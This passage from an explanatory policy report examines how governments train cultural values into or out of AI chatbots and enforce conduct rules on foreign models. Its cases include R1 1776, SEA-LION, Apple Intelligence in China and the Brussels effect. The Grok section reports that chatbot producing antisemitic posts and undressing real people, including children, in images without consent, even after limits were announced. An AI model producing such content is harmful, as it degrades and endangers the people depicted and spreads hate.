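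A taboo can also be narrower than intended. DeepSeek-R1 refused direct questions about sensitive subjects or answered them with stock phrases, but it showed no sign of censorship when Naseh and colleagues asked it to summarise or translate articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. Similarly, a model that won't insult the founder might still summarise someone else's insults. That may be acceptable if the founder law exempts translation and quotation.

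### Training a taboo out of a model

Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, did the reverse in early 2025. Its team wrote that it could not use DeepSeek-R1 without first reducing the model's bias and censorship, eWeek reports. The company identified about 300 censored topics, put together 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained the model further. It published the result as R1 1776, named after the year of American independence.

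In *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the model, Perplexity describes a test with more than 1,000 examples, in which people and AI judges rated how likely the model was to evade a question. Perplexity also reports that the model kept its reasoning ability. Naseh and colleagues then ran a larger independent test, using the 10,030 questions that the original R1 had refused or answered with stock phrases. R1 1776 didn't refuse any of these questions or answer them with stock phrases.

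Training a model to speak freely about a subject does not thereby teach it the facts, and R1 1776's answers were not always accurate. In one answer, it wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. For 600 of the questions, the researchers compared its answers with answers they had obtained from the original R1 without retraining it. Two OpenAI models judged the accuracy of the answers. One rated the original's answers more accurate in 58 per cent of cases, and the other in 62.5 per cent. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because the judges were AI models and the researchers were comparing Perplexity's model with a method of their own.

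*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that compressing a smaller version of R1 1776 made it refuse some topics again. This version began as Llama, which answered questions on Chinese politics. DeepSeek's training made it refuse them, and Perplexity's training made it answer them again. Compression stores each parameter less precisely so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. The compressed copy refused ten groups of topics, including Taiwan and human rights, none of which the full copy refused. Perplexity's own service ran the compressed copy until the company fixed the problem in April 2025.

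Perplexity's training therefore seems to have suppressed the old behaviour without erasing it. A chatbot that a ministry had trained to respect the founder could likewise return to its old behaviour if a school installed a compressed copy to save money.

### Teaching a model what people think

A government that wants a chatbot to represent its citizens' opinions has to teach it more than a taboo. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* reports an attempt to teach opinions to two small models, Poland's Bielik and China's Qwen3-4B. The test was again the question of how important God is in a person's life, which the models answered on behalf of various types of people.

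Czolgowski and Iyasele picked the five types of people each model represented worst, who were all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen. They then trained each model on those groups' most common answers to about 200 other survey questions, leaving out everything about religion. Bielik got 1,180 examples and Qwen got 1,003. Because the models had never seen the answer to the question about God, improving on it would mean they had learned something general about these groups.

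The training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. If $W$ is one of the model's tables of parameters, the adapted model uses

$W'=W+\dfrac{\alpha}{r}BA$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin tables, $r$ is how thin they are, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. In this study $r$ was 16. A table with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million numbers, but $B$ and $A$ together would have only about 131,000, less than 1 per cent as many. Training took 13.6 minutes for Bielik and 4.9 minutes for Qwen on a single GPU.

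Bielik improved for all five groups. On the ten-point scale, its average error fell from about 3.1 points to 2.6, and the average improvement across the groups was 16.8 per cent. Qwen got worse for four of its five groups and stayed the same for the other. Its average error rose from about 5.2 points to 5.9. With only five groups, that rise could have been chance after the researchers corrected for running several tests. They suspect that Qwen was too small to learn the pattern, or that its earlier training had made it less likely to give low ratings to God.

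Bielik's improvement came at other groups' expense. The training had pushed its answers towards higher ratings for nearly everybody:

| Groups outside the training | Average change in Bielik's error | Groups that improved | Groups that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | +50.2% | 3 | 20 |
| Slovak | −10.4% | 20 | 3 |
| Other American | +6.3% | 6 | 6 |

For older Chinese men with little education, the error rose from about 1.1 points to 4.0. Across all the groups not included in the training, the average change was too small to be statistically significant, so a regulator who looked only at the average would have missed this increase.

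A country that adapts a chatbot for its own citizens may not mind if the chatbot misrepresents people abroad, but it should worry more that training on some Americans made the model worse at representing half of the others. A chatbot trained on the views of our imaginary country's majority could easily become worse at representing a religious minority. The study tested only one survey question, and opinions on marriage or politics may not shift in the same way.

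### Preference training

Ordinary preference training hardly changes a model's values, so Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset of 9,453 answer pairs with a clearer contrast, in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. They then tried several training methods on a small Llama model.

Proximal policy optimization, which penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, changed the model's support for immigration by 0.02 at most. Direct preference optimization (DPO) had a large effect when it reinforced the model's existing position, raising the probability of a supportive answer by 0.53. When the researchers rewarded opposition to immigration instead, the model shifted towards it, but opposition did not become its main position. This is a drawback for teaching culturally specific values, since a foreign model often starts with little inclination towards them.

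Fine-tuning on examples is better than DPO at replacing a view. Liu and colleagues started with eleven versions of Llama, ranging from one that sided entirely with Republicans to one that sided almost entirely with Democrats. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly even mix of both parties' answers brought every version close to the middle. With DPO, an even mix left each version near where it had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of examples from the other side.

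These results come from questions that the training had covered in different words. On other questions, the models shifted in the same direction but by less, and adding one-sided examples stopped helping once they made up about 70 per cent of the total. So a developer can probably train a chatbot to treat the founder respectfully in situations the developer anticipates, but should expect a weaker effect in others.

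#### The judge may have values too

Some kinds of preference training use a reward model, a second AI model that scores the first one's answers. Developers usually build it from an existing language model, and it can keep that model's leanings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love". One built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same data.

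The pattern held across many words and prompts, and the researchers traced it to the models before any post-training. When they trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference was hard to remove. A ministry could therefore collect thousands of judgements from its own citizens and still end up with a reward model that partly reflects the biases of a foreign base model. Checking the base model's country of origin would not prevent this, since Gemma and Llama are both American.

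The base model doesn't determine everything, however. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) found that models with the same base but different post-training abandoned different moral verdicts under pressure. A model's post-training predicted which verdicts it would abandon much better than its base did, except in models trained without supervised fine-tuning, where the base was often a good predictor.

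### Continued pre-training on local text

The most thorough method short of building a new model is to resume pre-training on local text. AI Singapore, a national research programme, has used it for several generations of SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. *OpenSeal* (2026) lists earlier versions built on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen and trained further on between 100 billion and 500 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words). The programme has therefore been able to change foreign suppliers, including from American to Chinese ones, while keeping its own data and methods.

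The latest version of SEA-LION uses models from the American chip company NVIDIA. According to AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), continued pre-training of the larger model used 33.5 billion tokens and took nearly eight days on 32 GPUs. Post-training took another day on about 112 GPUs. At an assumed price of $4 per GPU-hour, the computing cost roughly $35,000. Staff, data and failed attempts probably cost much more, but many governments could still afford this.

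The results were good overall, but knowledge of a culture and the ability to recognise offences against it did not always improve together. The culture tests mainly check whether a model understands how local things and customs relate to each other. The safety test checks whether it can identify culturally inappropriate requests and answers. These are the larger model's scores out of 100:

| Language | Culture before | Culture after | Safety before | Safety after |
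|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 0.0 | 37.7 | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Filipino | 53.1 | 71.7 | 45.2 | 41.9 |
| Indonesian | 48.8 | 67.9 | 55.2 | 49.3 |
| Malay | 41.5 | 54.9 | 21.4 | 34.7 |
| Tamil | 18.8 | 47.5 | 0.0 | 65.6 |
| Thai | 50.2 | 62.0 | 30.4 | 32.3 |
| Vietnamese | 35.5 | 50.8 | 47.4 | 47.5 |

In Indonesian, the model learned a lot about the culture but became worse at recognising what would offend people. A regulator that used the culture score as evidence of compliance with the founder law could be badly wrong.

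The Filipino culture score is the best evidence that a model can apply norms as well as know them. It includes a test, written with Filipinos, in which the model must explain in its own words how to handle an everyday situation. The score rose by almost 19 points even though the continued pre-training included no Filipino data. Filipino examples in post-training and related languages in the rest of the data may have helped. The smaller SEA-LION model was less successful, and its culture score in Tamil fell from 10.2 to 3.3.

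The foreign base model limited what AI Singapore could do, partly because AI Singapore kept NVIDIA's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. This tokenizer needs about five times as many tokens for Tamil, Khmer and Lao as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer. Text in those languages therefore takes up more of the model's limited working space, and the model learns less from it.

The other limit is that SEA-LION may have learned some of an American model's opinions along with Southeast Asian languages. During post-training, a larger NVIDIA model acted as the teacher, correcting SEA-LION's answers token by token. AI Singapore then merged the result with NVIDIA's own version. Teacher models readily pass their preferences to students, but nobody seems to have measured whether that happened here.

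Training on more text in the local language might not give a foreign model local values. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes research by Jinnai that compared a model fine-tuned on English text reflecting Japanese morals with one fine-tuned on Japanese text reflecting Western morals. The first matched Japanese morals better. This is somewhat encouraging for a country with few books online, because it could write down its norms in English, or have them translated, and train a model on those.

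### Removing local values again

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also train it away from local values. For example, an American company took a model that followed China's political line, trained it not to, and published the result as R1 1776.

Values that contradict a model's earlier training may be especially easy to remove. Liu and colleagues took versions of Llama that had been through three rounds of training and trained them once more, towards the opposite party. The extra round reversed 25 to 28 per cent of the relevant answers in versions that had favoured one party throughout, and 62 to 83 per cent in versions that later rounds had already switched from one party to the other. A foreign model that a ministry had trained to be less irreverent would resemble the second group. The experiment covered only one model and American party politics, so the figures may differ considerably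 for other models and subjects.

Local values are probably more durable if they are present from the start of training, which gives a country some reason to build its own model. But if the developer publishes the weights, others can retrain even a domestic model to remove those values. Retraining a model as large as the full DeepSeek-R1 is too expensive for most universities, let alone a student. However, once one company has removed the restrictions and put the result online, everyone else can download it.

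## Whether a state can enforce conduct rules on foreign models

A foreign developer that has no staff in a country and earns almost nothing there may see no reason to stop its chatbot from insulting the country's founder, even if it could. The regulator then has to find someone within its reach who can stop the insults, such as a phone maker, an app store or a local company that sells access to the chatbot.

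### Where a state can act

| Means | Hosted service | Open-weight model that users run themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Licence before launch | Works on developers that want to operate openly | Covers companies that offer the model to the public, but not private users |
| Blocking | Stops most people | Can close off download sites, but not copies that people already have |
| Fines | Work if the developer has money or staff in the country | The developer may earn nothing there, and users are hard to find |
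| App stores | Can remove the app, though the website may remain | Can remove apps that run models on phones, with little effect on laptops |
| Device makers | Can change or switch off a built-in assistant | Little effect unless devices reject unapproved software |
| Local deployers | Have to obey local law like any other business | The same, if they serve the public |
| Hosts | Can cut off a service that runs on computers in the country | Can delete weights from a local website, but can't reach a home computer |

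China relies heavily on licences. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* are the legal basis for registering chatbots before launch, but they cover only services open to the public in China. Companies and universities that develop AI for their own use are exempt, according to China Briefing's *How to Interpret China's First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures*, so a bank could give its staff a chatbot that no official had tested.

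The Measures do not expressly forbid people in China from using a chatbot based abroad, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023) points out. If a foreign service breaks Chinese law, the internet regulator can ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against it, which would normally mean a block. The draft also included a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but the government dropped it, according to Zhang's *China* (2023), a report for the Law Library of Congress. For a large developer, the fine would have been trivial compared with losing the Chinese market.

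Even a large fine may achieve nothing if the company has no assets in the country. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the European Union and called the decision unenforceable. To help prevent this, the EU's AI Act requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, although many open-source developers are exempt.

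Italy's dispute with DeepSeek shows how much the open weights matter. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the company how it handled personal data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from the Italian app stores. Italians could still download the weights and run the model themselves. This was no great problem for a privacy rule, because a model running on a computer in Milan needn't send anything to China, but it would be a problem for the founder law, because the downloaded model could still insult the founder.

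For open-weight models, local deployers are probably the best target for enforcement. Few people run a model at home, and a state can find and fine a local company that builds a homework app on foreign weights. A deployer can also act against its users, though not against a student running a private copy. Under a 2024 Chinese technical document, services were to suspend anyone who entered illegal or harmful material three times in a row or five times in a day, though a later draft let companies set the number.

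### Apple's wait in China

Apple Intelligence is a set of AI features for iPhones and other Apple devices. It can rewrite an email, summarise notifications, remove a stranger from a photograph or pass some requests to ChatGPT. Apple launched it in the United States in October 2024 and in the European Union in April 2025. Apple couldn't offer the same product in China, where ChatGPT is not available.

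In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed that Apple had chosen his company as its partner for AI features on iPhones in China. Apple still had no approval to launch in March 2026, when Apple Intelligence features appeared overnight on some Chinese iPhones by mistake. The features relied on Google's reverse image search, which China blocks, according to The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval*. You Yunting, a Shanghai lawyer, warned that Apple could face penalties even for an accidental launch. Apple said it had quickly fixed the glitch and that a launch would depend on approval, City News Service reported.

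On 15 July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration published a list of seven smartphone AI services it had cleared, from Apple, Samsung and five Chinese phone makers. These were its first approvals of AI models specifically for phones, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). The Next Web's *Apple trained its own AI model for China* puts Apple's wait at roughly 22 months, although October 2024 to July 2026 is closer to 21.

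Apple then needed another permit, from the industry ministry, which decides which phones may connect to Chinese networks. In October the ministry added Apple Intelligence and two Alibaba models to its permits for several iPhones, according to InternetUA's *Китай схвалив використання ШІ від Alibaba в iPhone* (2026). TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026) reports that developers received a test version on 4 November and that Apple planned a public release in December. On that schedule, Chinese customers will have waited about 26 months for Apple Intelligence.

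In August, Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that Apple had also trained its own large language model for China with Alibaba's support (republished in The Standard as *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support*). Neither company commented, and it wasn't clear how Apple's model would work alongside the Chinese ones. In the test version, Alibaba's Qwen helps with Siri, writing and questions about images. Baidu, a Chinese search company, has confirmed that it is also working with Apple, but reports differ about its role.

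If Reuters is right, Apple is the first foreign company with approval to offer its own model in China, though other foreign companies already had approval for AI services. A Mercedes-Benz voice assistant passed state filing in 2025, according to the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). Mercedes built it on Skylark, a model from the Chinese company Douyin.

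#### Control through the device

Apple's system would also give the state a way to enforce its rules after launch. Bloomberg described the plan in February 2025, according to 9to5Mac's *Report reveals details of how Apple Intelligence will work in China*. Alibaba would supply on-device software to check and modify the output of Apple's models. The government could request changes through Alibaba to the information users receive. A phone with an out-of-date model would switch off Apple Intelligence until it had downloaded the new one. The system would apply only to devices sold in China, so it would not cover iPhones brought in from abroad.

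Code in a test version of Apple's software later matched part of this account. TechNode reports that the code described a required "security mechanism" from a local company, which phones would download and update automatically. Users' requests would stay on the phone, and neither Apple nor the local company would receive them.

Because Apple controls updates, a government can control a model that runs on a citizen's own device, and it can do so without reading anyone's conversations. But a student who downloads open weights to a laptop can refuse every update and run a dozen other models that no regulator has approved.

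### A rule about behaviour or a demand for a local partner

As written, China's registration system is mostly a conduct rule, and the July 2026 list treats Apple and Huawei alike. But Apple was able to register only with Chinese partners, and officials had told foreign companies to expect this.

In November 2024, a senior official at China's Cyberspace Administration told the *Financial Times* that foreign companies faced a "difficult and long process" unless they worked with local groups. Approval would be comparatively "simple and straightforward" with a Chinese partner, 9to5Mac reported. If approval depended only on a model's answers, having a local partner would not make it easier.

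For a few months the partner requirement had been close to a written rule, because the technical document of early 2024 let companies build public services only on registered models. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* warned that enforcing this would hurt the many Chinese start-ups that used Meta's Llama 2, and suggested it might signal a wish for a Chinese "sovereign" model. The technical document had no legal force, but companies tended to follow it because regulators used it to assess them.

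In practice, the rule excluded nearly every foreign model, though it looks neutral. Meta could in principle have registered Llama, but foreign developers had little reason to apply in a country they didn't serve. The government dropped the rule in May 2024 after Chinese companies and experts objected, according to *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024). The official's advice to foreign companies came six months later, so the preference for local partners outlasted the written rule.

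Apple also had practical reasons to want a partner. Alibaba already had registered models and experience with the unpublished part of China's test. Apple also needed a Chinese company to do the work that ChatGPT does elsewhere. 王 (2026) notes in *苹果选择千问，阿里AI拿到大结果* that the Chinese writing tools offer "Compose with Qwen" where the foreign version offers "Compose with ChatGPT". Apple might have chosen a Chinese supplier for this even if regulators had been indifferent.

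The local security mechanism is harder to explain as a business choice. It gives officials a Chinese company to call when they want a change, and Alibaba can't refuse as easily as Apple could. It adds a provenance rule about who controls the filter to the conduct rule about what the filter must block. A foreign company that registered a model with no Chinese help would be the clearest evidence against a general requirement to have a Chinese partner. None of the foreign approvals described here is an example, although the reports do not say which models Samsung uses.

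Such a requirement can also put a developer in conflict with its own government. When China registered Apple's service, members of the US Congress were considering restrictions on American companies' reliance on Chinese AI (Tolomia, 2026, *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout*). A law that only barred Apple's assistant from insulting someone would have been much less likely to cause such a conflict.

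### Three actions against Grok

Most countries have no licensing system like China's and act after something has gone wrong. Turkey, Indonesia and Malaysia took this approach with xAI's Grok, which is also part of the social network X.

| | Turkey, July 2025 | Indonesia, January 2026 | Malaysia, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Criminal laws against insulting the president, Atatürk and religious values | A duty on online services to keep prohibited content off their systems | A communications law against obscene and offensive content |
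| Measure | A court order against about fifty posts | A temporary block on Grok | Two warnings, then a temporary block |
| Company's response | Removed offensive posts and reversed a change to Grok, amid a wider scandal | Restricted image editing and sent the ministry a list of safeguards | Pointed to its system for user complaints, then restricted image editing |
| Outcome | Grok stayed available | Access returned on 1 February, under supervision | Access returned on 23 January |

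The Turkish order covered posts that Grok had already written, so it did not by itself prevent new insults. In the same week, Grok praised Hitler and wrote other antisemitic posts, causing outrage in many countries. xAI apologised for those posts, blamed a change to Grok's instructions and removed it. The insults in Turkey also came soon after a change to Grok. Grok may therefore have become more polite in Turkey largely because people elsewhere objected to its antisemitic posts.

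In January 2026, there were complaints that users were asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including some children. Malaysia's regulator warned the company on 3 and 8 January. It found the replies inadequate because they relied mainly on users to report abuse, and it blocked Grok on 11 January, a day after Indonesia did. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

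The blocks probably contributed to this decision, but they can't have been the only reason. Authorities in Britain, India, the European Union and California were also demanding answers or opening investigations. The blocks were also weak. Grok's account on X described the Malaysian one as easy to get round with a virtual private network (VPN), a service that makes a user appear to be in another country.

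Indonesia and Malaysia won a change in how Grok worked, which Turkey's order did not require, but the change did not fully solve the problem. Reuters reporters tested Grok after X announced the new limits and found that it still often produced sexualised pictures of people, even when told that the person had not consented. Both governments restored access based on the company's promises and said they would keep monitoring it.

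### The European ban on nudification apps

The European Union chose a general prohibition, and its ban on non-consensual sexual images began to apply in December 2026. A company that breaks one of the AI Act's prohibitions risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and authorities can also make it withdraw the product. These penalties are serious threats to X or Google. The ban is only days old, so it is too early to know how the EU will use them against nudification apps.

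Many apps of this kind come from small companies that hide their owners and have few assets in Europe. A fine set as a percentage of turnover may be small, and the companies can reopen under another name. Officials will probably have more success asking app stores, advertising networks and payment companies to stop dealing with them, since these businesses have offices in Europe and little reason to defend such customers.

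The ban is least useful against somebody who runs an open-weight image model at home. The AI Act puts no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so other laws have to cover them. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to share sexual images of this kind without consent. Police can enforce such laws once a picture is circulating, whichever model made it, but they may never learn of a picture that stays on the user's laptop.

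### Shared prohibitions and market size

States seem to find widely shared prohibitions easier to enforce, mainly because others help enforce them. In May 2025, Civitai, an American website where users share image models, banned material depicting real people under pressure from payment companies and new laws. The ban made it harder for people anywhere to make such images, including in countries that had never contacted Civitai. Payment companies are unlikely to press a website to delete a model because it mocks our imaginary country's founder.

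Governments that share a value can also use their combined markets as leverage, while a government with a culturally specific demand has only its own. Malaysia has about 35 million people, and X could probably have accepted losing Grok's users there. It was less able to ignore complaints from Malaysia, Indonesia, Britain, India and the European Union in the same fortnight.

The Grok cases are weak evidence for this by themselves. Turkey asked for less than the other two, and it acted against written posts, while they acted against pictures that harmed identifiable people. A company may also find it easier to restrict one editing function than to anticipate every sentence that a Turkish court would consider an insult. China, the state that enforces culturally specific values most thoroughly, gets very little help from abroad.

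China can enforce conduct rules on foreign models partly because companies want its customers. Apple was willing to spend two years seeking approval and, apparently, to train a separate model. Developers decide on commercial grounds whether to keep a separate version for one country or change the product for everyone, and the decision depends on more than the country's size. But a country with a small market will rarely get a separate version from Apple unless it can use one made for another country.

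Even a large market doesn't guarantee compliance. Apple has kept its newest assistant, Siri AI, off iPhones and iPads in the European Union, and on its *macOS 27* page it blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. That explanation isn't neutral, because Apple has an interest in turning Europeans against the law. Still, Apple chose to withhold the product from a market of about 450 million people rather than change it. Siri AI is also missing from the Chinese release.

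A state also needs to be able to do without the product. China could keep Apple waiting because Huawei, Xiaomi and other local companies were already selling phones with AI assistants. Waiting doesn't seem to have hurt Apple much either. Its shipments in China rose 24.4 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, before the features arrived, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China*.

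Our imaginary country is in a weaker position because its citizens have no good local substitute for foreign chatbots. If it blocked a popular one over a joke about the founder, its students and businesses would suffer more than the developer, and the developer would know this. A domestic industry could therefore make conduct rules easier to enforce, even if its models had no better values than foreign ones. Until the country has such an industry, the government will probably have more success enforcing its rules on the schools, phone companies and software firms that supply foreign chatbots to its citizens, since they can't easily leave the country.

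## Whether rules made in one market change models sold in others

A country too small to get its own version of a chatbot may still get one that a larger market has changed. When the European Union makes a rule, a developer can comply only in Europe or change the product it sells everywhere. If developers usually change it everywhere, the citizens of our imaginary country will use chatbots shaped partly by European rules that their parliament never voted on. They might welcome such rules on safety testing but resent them on values. Their government would also want to know whether its founder law could have the same effect abroad.

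### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this process the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and a 2020 book. She argues that the EU can set worldwide standards without a treaty because companies find it cheaper to follow its rules everywhere. An older name for the idea, the California effect, comes from the belief that carmakers responded to California's strict exhaust limits by selling cleaner cars throughout the United States.

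The theory has five conditions, which Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests*, explain in these terms:

- The market must be so large that leaving it would cost a company more than complying.
- The government needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the legal power to enforce them.
- It must prefer strict standards and be willing to punish companies that ignore them.
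- The target must be inelastic, so that the company can't escape the rule by moving. A bank can move its traders from Paris to Singapore, but a chatbot company can't move its French customers.
- The product must be non-divisible, which means that making different versions for different markets is very expensive.

Our imaginary country fails the first condition. China has size, capacity and strict rules, but developers often already make separate products for it, as Apple did when it trained a model only for China. Most of the debate about the EU and AI concerns the last condition.

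Scholars call a rule's spread abroad *de facto* when companies follow it where no law requires them to, and *de jure* when other governments copy it into their own law. De facto spread can lead to de jure spread, because a company that already follows an EU rule in its home market may lobby for a law there that puts its local competitors to the same expense. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* adds two more routes: treaties or technical standards based on EU rules, and EU laws that apply directly to foreign companies. Direct application is easy to mistake for de facto spread. An American developer that documents its model for European customers is obeying EU law, and de facto spread occurs only if it also does this for customers in places where no law requires it.

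### One version or two

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) divides a company's choice into two steps. The company first decides whether the strict market is worth keeping. If it is, the company must build a compliant version, and it then decides whether to sell that version everywhere or keep a looser one for the rest of the world. It pays for the compliant version either way, so only the additional costs of each option matter to the second decision.

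Let $D$ be the yearly cost of keeping the looser version as well, and $P$ the company's yearly profit outside the strict market. Let $\ell$ be the share of that profit it would lose because some customers there dislike the strict version, and $V$ the extra running costs of applying the rule to them. The company sells one version everywhere if

$D>\ell P+V$

The following numbers are invented. They describe a developer that earns $1 billion a year outside whichever market makes the rule.

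| Rule | Cost of keeping two versions ($D$) | Loss from applying the rule everywhere ($\ell P+V$) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep test records and publish a summary of the training data | $5 million | $1 million | One version |
| Make the model harder to misuse, which requires changes to its training | $60 million | $20 million | One version |
| Never insult the founder, enforced with a filter and a line in the system prompt | $0.5 million | $10 million | Two versions |

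The cost of keeping two versions of a model depends mostly on how early in development they have to separate. Siegmann and Anderljung call this early or late "forking". If a safety rule affects the first stage of training, two versions may require two training runs. A late change is much cheaper. When European rules on driver assistance changed in 2018, Tesla used a software update to limit Autopilot in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

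A filter is among the last changes a developer can make to a chatbot. Suppose the ban on mocking the founder put off only one foreign customer in a thousand. Applying it everywhere would still cost the developer $1 million a year, twice the cost of a separate version. Cheap adaptation helps a country that wants a foreign chatbot to obey its law at home, but it also gives the developer little reason to extend the taboo to customers elsewhere.

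The size of the market affects both whether a developer complies with a rule and whether it applies that rule everywhere. If the developer earned $3 million a year in the founder's country, it would pay $0.5 million for a filter but leave if the law required a new $60 million training run. It would probably pay for that run to keep $400 million a year in Europe. Because Europe is a large part of the world market, a developer has less profit at stake elsewhere when it applies a European rule everywhere than when it applies a small country's rule everywhere.

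### Why culturally specific values usually stay local

A developer can also comply with several countries' documentation rules at once, because detailed records usually satisfy a country that asks for only a few. Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects*, calls two laws "nested" when everything that complies with the first also complies with the second. Safety rules are often nested too. But if the hostile neighbour required chatbots to teach that the founder was a war criminal, no single version could obey both countries, and the developer would need two even if the second were expensive.

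For these reasons, companies will probably follow one market's documentation and safety rules even in markets that don't require them, but they probably won't carry over its culturally specific values. There are some exceptions.

Social networks are harder to divide by country than chatbots. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, a 2022 analysis of the draft Act, uses the example of LinkedIn, whose algorithms learn from users in many countries and show them to one another. Rules made in one market tend to affect the whole of such a platform. Google, Facebook and other companies applied the EU's 2016 code of conduct on illegal hate speech worldwide, although countries disagree a great deal about hate speech. Siegmann and Anderljung add that a few large companies can adopt such a code together, so none of them loses customers to a more permissive rival. A chatbot usually answers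 one person at a time, so its developer can give a Turkish user a different answer without changing the answer a Canadian user gets.

Rules on training data may also spread further than rules on output. If a developer respects a French newspaper's opt-out from AI training, the newspaper's articles will also be missing from the model Brazilians use, unless the developer trains a second model that includes them. A country that wanted to influence foreign models might therefore do better with a rule on training data than with a rule on output, if its market were large enough. A duty to train on local data would have the opposite effect, because developers could be forced to build separate models if several countries imposed one.

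Finally, the stricter rules can come from a developer's home market. DeepSeek sells mainly in China and gives its weights away, so it has little foreign profit to lose by publishing a model that follows Chinese rules, as it did with R1. Siegmann and Anderljung had predicted that Chinese rules might spread through Chinese companies' exports. This doesn't always happen, since Alibaba seems to have applied most of QwQ-32B's restrictions only on its own website.

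### What happened with privacy

The best evidence on whether companies choose one version for all markets comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. It gives people rights such as seeing the data a company holds about them, and companies that break it face large fines. Google and Facebook changed their privacy policies for users everywhere, and Microsoft extended similar rights to consumers worldwide, according to AdExchanger's *The GDPR Effect Will Reverberate Way Beyond Europe*. People often cite these companies as proof of the Brussels effect.

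Frankenreiter checked whether Google and Facebook were typical. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week, where possible, from November 2017 to October 2019, including those that 357 sites outside the EU showed to American users. About half of these 357 sites added substantial new text to their American policies around the time the GDPR took effect. But only 18 per cent rewrote their policies as thoroughly as Google and Facebook, and only a small minority gave Americans the full European protections. Amazon changed its European policy but not its American one. Pinterest showed everybody the same text, which limited certain rights to users in Europe.

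*Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024) seems to have found the opposite. Among 177 companies, 75 per cent used the same privacy policy for Americans and Europeans. This figure could mislead, because the same text can grant the two groups different rights, as Pinterest's policy does. But the other findings fit the one-version calculation quite well. Companies were more likely to extend a protection to Americans if it was cheap to provide, as the researchers explain in NYU Law's *Catching Spills*. The best predictor was whether a company had an office in the EU. Perhaps European staff persuade their American colleagues to take the law seriously, a cause the calculation leaves out.

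Companies' behaviour is better evidence than their policies. Mahieu and colleagues had volunteers in Canada and the EU ask 35 airlines and social media companies for copies of their personal data, and compared the replies with those in studies from 2013. Companies had become better at answering both Canadians and Europeans, although Canada's federal law had not changed. The researchers mostly credit the EU's threat of strong enforcement. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, however, found no sign that companies improved their American policies out of fear of European fines. Both findings could be right, because fear of a fine may lead a company to set up a procedure for Europeans, which it can then let Canadians use at little extra cost.

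Online tracking is different, because advertisers pay for the data and a company that stops collecting it loses money on every visitor. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, visited the same 525 popular websites from ten countries. On average, the sites connected to 50.5 per cent fewer trackers when the visitor was in Germany or Spain than when outside the EU. Yet 28 per cent of the sites showed a cookie banner in all ten countries. Prasad, Vora and colleagues (2026), in *RegTrack*, compared 743 sites from eight locations and found about 80 per cent fewer advertising and tracking domains, before the visitor had agreed to anything, in places under the GDPR.

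Many websites therefore copied the banner everywhere but limited tracking only where the law required it. Yu and colleagues call this a "Brussels shield", which protects Europeans but does little for anyone else. The results also show that companies can easily tell where a visitor is. A chatbot developer could use the same methods to apply the founder law only inside the founder's country.

Frankenreiter thinks that the cost of keeping two versions explains few of the global changes he found, and that some companies made them for good publicity or a reputation for privacy. The reason matters to people in other countries. Everyone may gain if a company extends a protection because customers everywhere like it, but if the company only wants to avoid the expense of a second version, customers abroad may pay for something they did not want, under a law they had no say in.

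### What Siegmann and Anderljung predicted for AI

In August 2022, before ChatGPT and while the AI Act was still a draft, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively expected both kinds of spread for parts of the Act. They were most confident about "high-risk" systems, such as AI in medical devices and software for managing workers, and about duties such as risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity. They expected little de facto spread from the Act's prohibitions, because a company can stop selling a banned product in Europe and keep selling it elsewhere.

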